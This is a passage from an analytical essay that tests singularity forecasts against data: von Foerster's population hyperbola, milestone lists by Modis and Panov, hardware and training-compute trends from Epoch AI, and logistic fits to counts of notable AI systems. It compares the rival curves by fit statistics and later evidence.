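N is the number of people and t is the year. The fitted exponent is 0.990 ± 0.009, close enough to 1 that the curve is practically a plain hyperbola. The pole is at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, which corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's title. The 24 population estimates scatter around the curve by about 7%. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) compared population estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with a plain hyperbola whose pole is in 2027, and found an R² of 0.996.

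Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that the pole had been stable for centuries. They wrote that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those errors are roughly a quarter of the time then remaining for the first two and a seventh for Napoleon. The older data don't constrain the pole tightly, though. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a pole near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit by eye. That curve fits the most reliable data worst, because it implies that population grew by half between 1900 and 1958, when it actually grew by about three quarters.

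The next table compares the 1960 formula with United Nations estimates. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
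| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The formula predicted the level of population well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), considers it more accurate than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population fell behind the formula only in the mid-1990s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the change to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994.

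The growth rate departed from the hyperbola much earlier than the population level did. On a hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The change wasn't apparent in the population level for decades because population had started out above the curve and took a long time to fall to it.

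Korotayev dates the departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s. His date is earlier partly because his hyperbola uses a larger constant than the original. It gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, compared with 3.3 billion in the original, so the actual population falls below his curve sooner.

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The date of the pole has passed, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna that marked the day.

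The demographer Dean Spears, whom Último Segundo also cites, attributes the failure to a misunderstanding of what caused the population boom. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying, and death rates could not keep falling at the same pace. Birth rates then fell too. The 1960 paper had called for a deliberate control mechanism to cut the birth rate by about half, and the global rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

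By the usual standards this was an excellent model, with a plausible mechanism, a close fit over two millennia and about thirty years of good forecasts. But the data came from a period in which better technology reliably meant more surviving people, and contained no information about when that would stop. A hyperbola must fail by the date of its pole, but that date doesn't indicate how much sooner it will fail. Here the growth rate began to fall more than sixty years before the pole, when the formula was still predicting modest growth of about 1.5% a year. A forecaster who had tracked growth rates would have seen a clear gap between the formula and the actual figures in the 1980s, at least ten years before it showed in the population totals.

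### Turning milestones into a rate

The second case relies on lists of historical events rather than a measured quantity like population. In 2002 Theodore Modis published a list of what he considered the most important jumps in complexity since the Big Bang. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the 27 milestones on it from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He plotted the gap between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened, called the trend exponential, and put the singularity in 2045. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

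Panov calculated the rate at each milestone by dividing 1 by the number of years until the next milestone, and Korotayev applied this method to both lists. Modis's list puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and the next milestone, which combines modern physics, radio and the automobile, 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. The last milestone on a list has no rate because no milestone follows it.

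Korotayev then tried different poles and chose the one for which the rates came closest to a power law in x, the number of years left. The equations appear in full in Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*:

Modis–Kurzweil list: y = 2.054/x^1.003, pole in 2029, R² = 0.9989

Panov list: y = 1.886/x^1.01, pole in 2027, R² = 0.9991

The best-fitting exponential for the Modis–Kurzweil list has an R² of only 0.2755. Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil's curve is a hyperbola, and he is right that no single exponential describes it. But the exponential is a very weak alternative to compare the hyperbola with. Over ten billion years, its rate doubles about once every 700 million years, so it predicts the same rate of milestones when agriculture began as when the internet did, one every 140,000 years.

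The very high R² also owes a lot to the way the rate is calculated. Suppose that x years are left until the pole at one milestone, and that a fraction s of them is still left at the next. The gap is then (1 − s)x, and the rate is

y = 1/((1 − s)x)

The time left, x, is therefore part of the quantities on both axes. This definition produces the exponent of 1 unless s drifts steadily over time, and the only scatter comes from variation in s. The last column of the next table shows that this scatter is small. If the curve fitted perfectly with an exponent of exactly 1, every entry in that column would be the same.

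| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next (years) | Rate per year | Time left to 2029 ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 0.0000000018 | 1.8 |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 0.000000014 | 3.0 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.00000061 | 1.3 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.00016 | 1.8 |
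| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 0.0032 | 1.8 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.008 | 2.0 |
| Modern physics, radio, automobile | 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

The entries of 3.0 and 1.3 are the extremes of the list, while the rates cover eight orders of magnitude. R² measures the scatter relative to that range, so it was almost certain to be high. Even 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic timeline of the same length would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

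The rise from 0.97 to 0.9989 reflects how much more evenly the list's milestones are spaced on a logarithmic timeline than random dates would be. The even spacing could be a regularity of history, or it could arise because people who compile lists tend to merge events that seem too close together. One entry on Modis's list combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. If the transistor (1947) and Sputnik (1957) were separate milestones, the rate in 1947 would be one every ten years, four times the curve's rate.

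### How well the lists determine the pole

R² is also nearly useless for dating the pole. For most of the list, a few decades make no difference to the time left. Moving the pole by fifty years changes x by less than half a per cent for agriculture and by far less for anything older. Refitting the Modis–Kurzweil dates with the exponent fixed at 1 gives these scores:

| Assumed pole | R² | AIC gap |
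|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 | 6 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 0 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 | 2 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 | 14 |

Kurzweil's singularity date of 2045 fits almost as well as 2029. The AIC gap is strong evidence against 2100, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the last few milestones, whose dates and selection are the easiest to dispute.

Different methods also give different poles for the same list. Panov fitted a geometric sequence in which each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and got a pole of 2004 for the whole list and 2064 for human history alone. Korotayev fitted a power law and got 2027. Sergey Grinchenko found a pole in 1981 from a similar series of milestones, and in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated either 1921 or 2025 from another record.

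Korotayev finds it more impressive that two lists with no source in common lead to nearly the same equation. He has many complaints about the accuracy, selection and dating of the milestones, and says he took the lists seriously only after seeing the two fits. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists, and between 400 million and 150,000 years ago Modis has ten milestones where Panov has seven.

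But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If lists that disagree about which events mattered produce the same curve, the curve may not depend much on the events. The shared exponent follows from the definition of the rate. The constants near 2 mean that each gap takes about half the time left before the pole, a fraction that depends on how finely the compiler divides history. The poles are close together partly because both compilers worked at around the same time and ended their lists with events of the 1990s. Korotayev himself sees a high degree of coincidence in the matching dates and advises against taking the match too seriously.

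### The logistic reading and its test

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own list, forecasting in 2002 that the rate of change was about to stop accelerating and begin to decline. Korotayev reports that Modis places the maximum rate of change around 2000 and treats it as the midpoint of a logistic curve. On this view, an apparent exponential is the lower part of an S-curve. The earlier milestones aren't enough to determine whether this is right.

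Later milestones could show whether the trend is exponential or logistic, and Modis returned to the question with twenty more years of data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he writes that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none of them appeared. The logistic trend predicts the next one around 2033. He sees this as confirmation that the concept of a singularity is unnecessary.

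Modis's trend is exponential only when plotted against milestone number. Its predicted milestones are seven and then three years apart, and if the gaps kept shrinking in that proportion, the trend would reach a pole in about 2020. The logistic reading instead implies a gap of nearly 40 years after the internet and the genome, similar to the previous two gaps of 50 and 45 years.

Korotayev's hyperbola would also have failed Modis's test by now. Its constant of 2.054 and its pole in 2029 imply that the next three milestones after the internet should have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

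An advocate of the hyperbola could reply that the first two milestones arrived on time. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks from a few examples. Modis would presumably not count these as "cosmic" milestones. He suggests that the milestone due around 2033 may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, so people could cite the same technology as confirming either forecast, depending on when they say it arrived.

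Neither list has a rule for deciding what counts as a milestone. Modis compiled his list, made the forecasts and judged the outcome himself, so the absence of milestones after 2000 is weak evidence. The test was also easy for the logistic curve to pass, because the curve predicted no milestone before 2033 and could fail only if Modis recognised one before then.

### Does the acceleration come from hindsight?

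Critics of milestone lists suspect that people notice more of the recent past. A list may separate the steam engine from the automobile but treat a hundred million years of evolution as one step. Under the Weber–Fechner law of perception, the smallest change a person notices is proportional to the existing amount, so a weight that is noticeable in an empty hand may go unnoticed when added to a heavy load. If people perceive historical time the same way, a compiler will leave gaps between milestones proportional to their distance from the present. The rate of listed milestones will then follow a hyperbola with its pole at the date of the list, even if history did not accelerate.

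The fit to the Modis–Kurzweil list has a pole in about 2000. Its R² of 0.9986 is excellent, but the AIC gap of 6 counts against it. Nearly all of that gap comes from one entry, the internet and the genome, which Modis dated to five years before his reference year. Because so much depends on that date, the fit can't rule out a purely perceptual explanation.

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that the curves in these two lists come mainly from a real acceleration. World population is the best support for this, because it grew hyperbolically until about 1970 and nobody selects its values for their historical importance.

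His 2018 article also describes a possible link between population and milestones. Alexey Fomin calculated that the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's human-era milestones and the next. If population follows a plain hyperbola, the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor, so the rate of milestones rises in proportion to population. The mechanism would be the one in Heylighen's model, where a larger population improves technology faster.

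The record of world population is a good reason to believe in some acceleration during human history, but it doesn't support acceleration in the billions of years before that. It also counts against a pole in the 2020s, because if milestones depend on population growth, they should have begun to slow when that growth stopped being hyperbolic. Korotayev drew this conclusion in 2018. He saw no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029, and interpreted the pole as a sign of an inflection point, after which development slows down. He thought the slowdown had already begun, a few decades before the pole, as it had for population.

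Lists compiled in different periods would provide a better test. If the pole is perceptual, it should move with the compiler's date, so a list from 1900 should give a pole in the early twentieth century and a list from 1950 should give one near mid-century. If the acceleration is real, the pole should be roughly the same each time. Of Adams's two results from 1909, the pole in 1921 fits the perceptual explanation because it is just ahead of his own time, while the pole in 2025 fits a real acceleration because it is close to Korotayev's dates.

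### From the pole to human-level AI

Korotayev has since co-written a much bolder forecast. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI arriving by 2027–2029 at "close to one", because these dates "surprisingly coincide" with those of the evolutionary singularity. They expect an era of 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could branch in different directions, and hope that people and AI will form a symbiosis that keeps it on a progressive path.

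The coincidence can't support a probability that high. Human-level AI may well arrive in those years, but the case for it has to come from evidence about AI, and the two curves track only population and milestones chosen by historians and physicists. Population stopped following its curve in the twentieth century, and the date of the milestone pole shifts by decades depending on the method and the period chosen, so a match within two or three years could easily be chance. Even a real and precisely dated pole would not show which technology was responsible, or whether growth was about to speed up or, as Korotayev argued in 2018, slow down.

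## Computing power: chips and training runs

Engineers measure computing power directly, so a record of it doesn't depend on opinions about which events mattered. Hardware records cover the speed, cost and density of chips and the machines that came before them. Records of training compute give the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each AI model.

### Hardware since the nineteenth century

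In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. People have since applied this exponential rule, Moore's law, to almost every measure of hardware performance. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested it on six longer series: data storage per unit of volume, cable bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The computing speed series, for example, runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so it can only rise.

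They fitted four curves to the logarithm of each series: an exponential, a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a broken exponential whose growth rate changes once, at whatever date fits best. They also allowed errors at neighbouring dates to be correlated, because treating them as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. Their hyperbola is

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, it is the hyperbola C/(T − t)^q with q = −1/λ, and its doubling time shrinks by roughly 0.69/q years every year. One parameter therefore separates the two curves, and λ was negative by a statistically significant margin in all six series.

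Choosing among the accelerating curves was much harder. The broken exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth, and the hyperbola had a better BIC than the double exponential in four of the six series. Nagy and colleagues consider these differences too small to rank the curves, and the error ranges too wide to date the poles. The exponential therefore fit worse than both a curve with a pole and one without. The broken exponential has some historical support, since the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War, but it can't predict the next break.

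In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) draw the bolder conclusion from the same analysis that people should take a finite-time singularity seriously. They argue that Kurzweil and others dismissed it only because they took the infinity literally. Like Sandberg, they read a pole as a sign that another kind of growth will take over. This reading adds no evidence that the curve was a hyperbola.

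The longer paper offers a mechanism. In its model, each record-breaking machine requires many separate steps and arrives when the slowest of them is finished. The cost of the technology falls as the probability that all the steps are finished rises. When that probability reaches 1, cost reaches zero and performance, its inverse, becomes infinite. This happens at a finite date only if there is a last possible date for finishing the steps. Without one, the model produces exponential or slower growth. The pole therefore depends on an assumption about deadlines that would need separate evidence.

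All these results are in-sample fits. The later paper *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of the total amount produced. The two performed almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If Wright's law is right, costs can follow a hyperbola only if production does too.

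### Transistor density on Intel chips

Burg and Ausubel applied the multi-logistic model to a narrower record. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest chip from Fairchild Semiconductor or Intel and calculated its transistors per square millimetre. They used density rather than transistors per chip because chips have also grown, doubling in area every 8.3 years. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months and then every 33, because it excludes the growth in area.

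They measured errors on a logarithmic scale and compared three curves by AICc:

| Curve | Fitted dates and speeds | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Broken exponential | doubles every 17 months from 1959, every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

Each of the two waves takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The gap of 14 points is strong evidence against the broken exponential, whose errors were also far from random, with every value since 1999 above the curve. But the table doesn't include a hyperbola or a single exponential, so the result shows only that the two waves fit better than the broken exponential.

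The six-wave fit is more interesting because it can be compared with the cascades of S-curves described earlier. The table converts the fit's ceilings from the powers of ten used in the original.

| Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Years since previous midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 6 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
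| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 8 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 9 |

(The last ceiling comes from the published error range, because the published central value is far outside that range and is presumably a misprint.)

Each wave raises density between 8 and 22 times, and the gaps between waves show no sign of shrinking. Steps of similar size at similar intervals produce an exponential envelope, and the waves' ceilings double about every 2.2 years. Over four decades, the waves together closely follow Moore's law. Burg and Ausubel conclude that their findings cast doubt on an exponential process, which is true of the path from year to year but not of the long-run trend.

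The number of waves is also less certain than the AICc suggests. Burg and Ausubel identified the six waves by searching the data for spurts of growth followed by several nearly flat years. A six-wave curve has 18 parameters, and the record has at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel connect the waves to inventions, including the planar transistor for the first, silicon-gate technology for the third and deep-ultraviolet lithography for the sixth, but the matches are loose. Engineers demonstrated deep-ultraviolet lithography in 1982 and manufacturers adopted it in the 1990s, while the sixth wave's midpoint is 2008.

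To look ahead, they drew another logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves. It suggests that density will level off after one or two more waves, which they call a speculative leap. A later chip shows that at least one more wave was needed. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. This is about ten times the ceiling of the sixth wave. Doubling every 33 months from about 9 million in 2013 would have given roughly 90 million. The comparison is rough because the H100 is a different kind of chip from a different manufacturer, but the simple exponential did well, while the six-wave equation fails unless someone adds a seventh wave. (Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to transistor counts for this kind of chip.)

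### How both results can hold

One group found that hardware progress was accelerating, while Burg and Ausubel found that it came in waves and had slowed since the early 1970s. Burg and Ausubel's record begins in 1959, when transistors had already replaced vacuum tubes in new computers. The other group's longer records include the much slower mechanical era, so they can show acceleration overall even if growth has slowed within the era of the chip.

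The two groups also measured different things, computer speed and transistor density. Speed depends on density, but also on the size of the chip, how fast the transistors switch and how many chips work together, so it can keep accelerating for a while after growth in density has slowed.

Neither group tested the other's model. The overall trend across a series of logistic waves can be faster than exponential, so the waves don't rule out acceleration over a longer period. But transistor density by itself is poor evidence for a hyperbola, because its doubling time lengthened from 17 months to 33, while the doubling time in hyperbolic growth keeps getting shorter.

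### Training compute up to 2024

Training compute is more directly related to AI progress than chip density is, because it also reflects how many chips developers use and for how long. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points. In 2024 Epoch AI analysed 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a well-known test or many papers cite it. Training compute for these models grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6.

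Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with a hyperbola and two broken exponentials. It repeated the comparison for frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release.

| Curve | BIC, all notable models | Share of bootstrap samples in which it beats the exponential | BIC, frontier models | BIC, frontier models without two AlphaGo systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
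| Exponential | 1351.9 | | 239.3 | 222.4 |
| Hyperbola | 1354.5 | 24% | 276.1 | 261.6 |
| Exponential with a change of growth rate | 1358.1 | 42% | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| Exponential with a jump and a change of growth rate | 1361.3 | 46% | 195.1 | 203.2 |

(The bootstrap shares are for all notable models.)

For all notable models, the exponential fits better than the hyperbola by only 2.7 points, or odds of about 4 to 1. In ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the models at a time, the hyperbola had a slightly smaller error, 3.24 against 3.27. Because many notable models are small, the data scatter too widely to show which curve fits better. With an error of this size, a typical model is a factor of about 60 above or below the trend.

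Broken exponentials did better than the simple exponential in over 40% of the bootstrap samples, but the date of the break varied between samples. For the curve whose growth rate changes at the break, that date could be anywhere from 2013 to 2023, and the growth rate afterward ranged from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

The frontier models scatter far less. Both broken exponentials fit them better than the simple one in every bootstrap sample, and the hyperbola did in none. The break came around 2018, with slower growth afterwards. The result doesn't depend on studying ten models at a time. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20, and each time the broken exponential with a jump fit best in all the samples.

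Epoch AI's article gives no equation for its hyperbola, so the hyperbola's score has to be interpreted with care. A hyperbola with a free exponent and a free pole could have imitated an exponential, and would then have scored worse than the exponential by no more than the BIC penalty for one extra parameter, which is less than 6 points here. This one scored 37 points worse, so either its parameters had limits that kept it away from an exponential or the fitting program stopped too early. The 37-point gap is evidence against a strongly curved hyperbola, but little evidence against one that is nearly exponential. A more flexible hyperbola would still have lost to the broken curves, because the best-fitting hyperbola on a series that slows down approaches an exponential, and the exponential scored 38 to 44 points worse than those curves.

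Two unusual systems exaggerate the slowdown. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go, used an exceptional amount of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. They came out shortly before the break, so they make earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. Excluding them raises the annual growth rate after the break from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold in the curve with a change of growth rate, and the jump no longer improves the score. The slowdown remains, but its lead over the simple exponential falls from 38 points to 21.

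### Breaks without ceilings

The starting date matters as much for training compute as it does for chips. In an earlier analysis from 2022, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, when deep learning took off, and about every 6 months since. Epoch AI saw this as a hint of smooth acceleration over the longer run. A hyperbola fitted to data from the 1950s onwards would look better than one fitted from 2010, but most of the improvement would come from a single change of pace. On a hyperbola, growth should also have continued to speed up after 2018.

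The burst of growth after 2010, followed by a slower period, resembles the stages that the multi-logistic model describes. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly at first by using existing chips, because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available. Growth may have slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because developers then had to build large dedicated clusters.

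Language models followed a similar pattern. In 2017 they were far smaller than the largest AI models, and the ten largest language models at each date grew about tenfold a year on average until 2024. The best-fitting break is in June 2020, around the release of GPT-3, when language models caught up with the largest AI models and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year. This looks like the upper half of an S-curve whose ceiling, the size of the largest AI models of any kind, was rising exponentially.

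A broken exponential has no ceiling, because after a break it grows at a new constant rate. Epoch AI fitted no logistic curves, so the 2018 break is evidence of a slowdown but does not show whether a plateau would follow. For the multi-logistic model to fit, growth would have to keep slowing in the following years.

### Training compute since 2024

The exponential has held up well on later data. Epoch AI had already checked its growth rates against past models, starting with GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4-fold a year from there gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, and 5-fold gives 8 × 10²⁵. Gemini Ultra, the largest model at that point, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This was an easy test, because the growth rates were calculated from data that included Gemini Ultra. Data only up to mid-2020 would have given a rate of 3.2-fold for all notable models or 6.9-fold for frontier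 models, so a forecast for the end of 2023 could have been anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test because it came out after the analysis. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the estimate for Gemini Ultra a little over a year and a half earlier, or 4.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar rate, 4.4-fold a year, for notable models from 2010 to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6.

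Faster chips account for the smallest part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three factors: the number of chips in a training run rose about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. A slowdown in chip technology would therefore have a limited effect on training compute as long as developers could buy more chips and run them for longer.

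But the best models are no longer always the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend.

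The reason is a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then refine it in a stage called post-training, which until recently used about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI could therefore gain more by expanding post-training on a smaller model than by doing a larger pre-training run.

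The growth curve for training compute now depends on which models an analyst includes. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, which means growth slowed sharply to at most about 1.6-fold a year. The largest training runs continued to grow exponentially over the same period, at 5-fold a year. Neither curve measures how fast ability improved, since the leading models became much better with little extra compute.

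Epoch AI expected the slowdown among leading models to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pre-training's compute catches up in eight months, and after that it can't grow faster than the whole training budget. GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders can't check the prediction because there is no public estimate of training compute for it or the other closed models released that year. The definition of training compute is also becoming less clear. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards both.

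Hardware purchases are easier to track from outside and provide an indirect check. The figures below come from several Epoch AI analyses, including *Trends in AI* and estimates of OpenAI's computing power and of the largest data centres.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4-fold | 2024–2025 |
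| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3-fold | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | since 2023 |

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the largest runs have taken a growing share of the world's AI hardware. That share can keep growing for some time, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the hardware in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Eventually, growth in training compute will have to slow to the growth rate of the hardware supply, even without limits on power or money.

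The hardware series show no sign of a hyperbola either. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull between two generations of chips. Chip performance per dollar also improves in steps. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. A short series could easily look like a logistic curve approaching its ceiling if it ends during a lull, and could look like a hyperbola if it ends during an upgrade.

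## Counts of AI systems and papers

Jin and colleagues base their case for the multi-logistic model on counts. Their main series is the running total of notable AI systems since 1950, and they check the result on papers, graphics chips and internet users. Unlike computing power, these totals depend on what someone decides to include.

### Three waves of notable systems

The series comes from Epoch AI through Our World in Data, a website that republishes research statistics. It has 60 yearly values between 1950 and 2023 and skips years without a notable system. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of AI systems by domain* (2025), a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art to be included. It also had to be notable in some way, for example through a paper with more than 1,000 citations. The learning requirement excludes programs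 made of hand-written rules, such as the expert systems behind the AI boom of the 1980s.

Jin and colleagues fitted a sum of three logistic curves with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm (damped least squares). The algorithm starts from a guess, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the squared error, and takes a step that should reduce it. An adjustable damping factor keeps the steps from overshooting. The errors are measured on the raw totals, so recent years affect the fit most.

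| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) | From about 3% to 97% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 | 1967–2020 |
| Deep learning | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 | 2009–2040 |

The forecast that AI will level off around 2035–2040 comes from the last column. The deep-learning wave reaches 97% of its ceiling in 2040, and a similar fit to papers does so in 2036. Under the published parameters, the rate of new systems peaks at 96 a year in 2024–2025, then falls to about 28 a year in 2035 and 10 in 2040. The running total in 2040 is about 1,700, a little over twice its 2023 level.

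The data end in 2023, when the most important wave, deep learning, had reached only 42% of its fitted ceiling. Ceilings are hard to estimate before a wave reaches its midpoint. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from industry, from academia and from collaborations between the two. For 2023, these three curves add up to 768 systems, close to the 771 on the curve for all systems. But their ceilings add up to 1,255, compared with 1,743 for the curve for all systems, so nearly the same data give long-run forecasts that differ by almost 500 systems.

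The published confidence bands don't reflect this uncertainty. Their formula resembles the one for a straight line and depends on the scatter around the curve and the distance from the middle of the data. Even the textbook form gives a range of about three systems on either side of the 2040 forecast.

The spacing of the waves is weak evidence on whether AI is speeding up. For the total, the midpoints are 36 and then 31 years apart, and each wave is larger than the one before, which would fit a hyperbola made of S-curves. For academic systems, however, the gaps grow from 28 to 31 years. The dates also match the usual history of AI only loosely, since the second wave grows fastest in 1993, during what historians of AI generally call the second "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest.

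### How the rival curves scored

The table gives scores on the total series for four alternatives to the multi-logistic curve. Reduced χ² is the squared error divided by the difference between the number of data points and the number of parameters, so lower is better.

| Curve | Reduced χ² | AIC | Average percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 14.46 | 168.55 | 3% | 0.9996 |
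| Log-periodic power law | 15.45 | 168.88 | 15% | 0.9995 |
| Single logistic | 462.21 | 371.08 | 50% | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 1600.71 | 443.68 | 35% | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 2322.37 | 467.94 | 122% | 0.9231 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the exponential's poor score strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. They did not fit a hyperbola. The closest model in their table is the log-periodic power law, which scores almost the same as the three waves, with an AIC gap of 0.33.

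Analysts of financial bubbles developed the log-periodic power law to describe prices that swing faster and faster before a crash. Its usual form is

y = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the critical date. The first two terms are a smooth power law leading up to T, and if m is negative, that power law is a hyperbola with exponent q = −m. The cosine adds swings whose size depends on C, pace on ω and timing on φ. Because the cosine contains the logarithm of the time left until T, each swing takes a fixed fraction of that time. When ω is about 9.1, the fraction is one half, so with sixteen years left, the next three swings last eight, four and two years.

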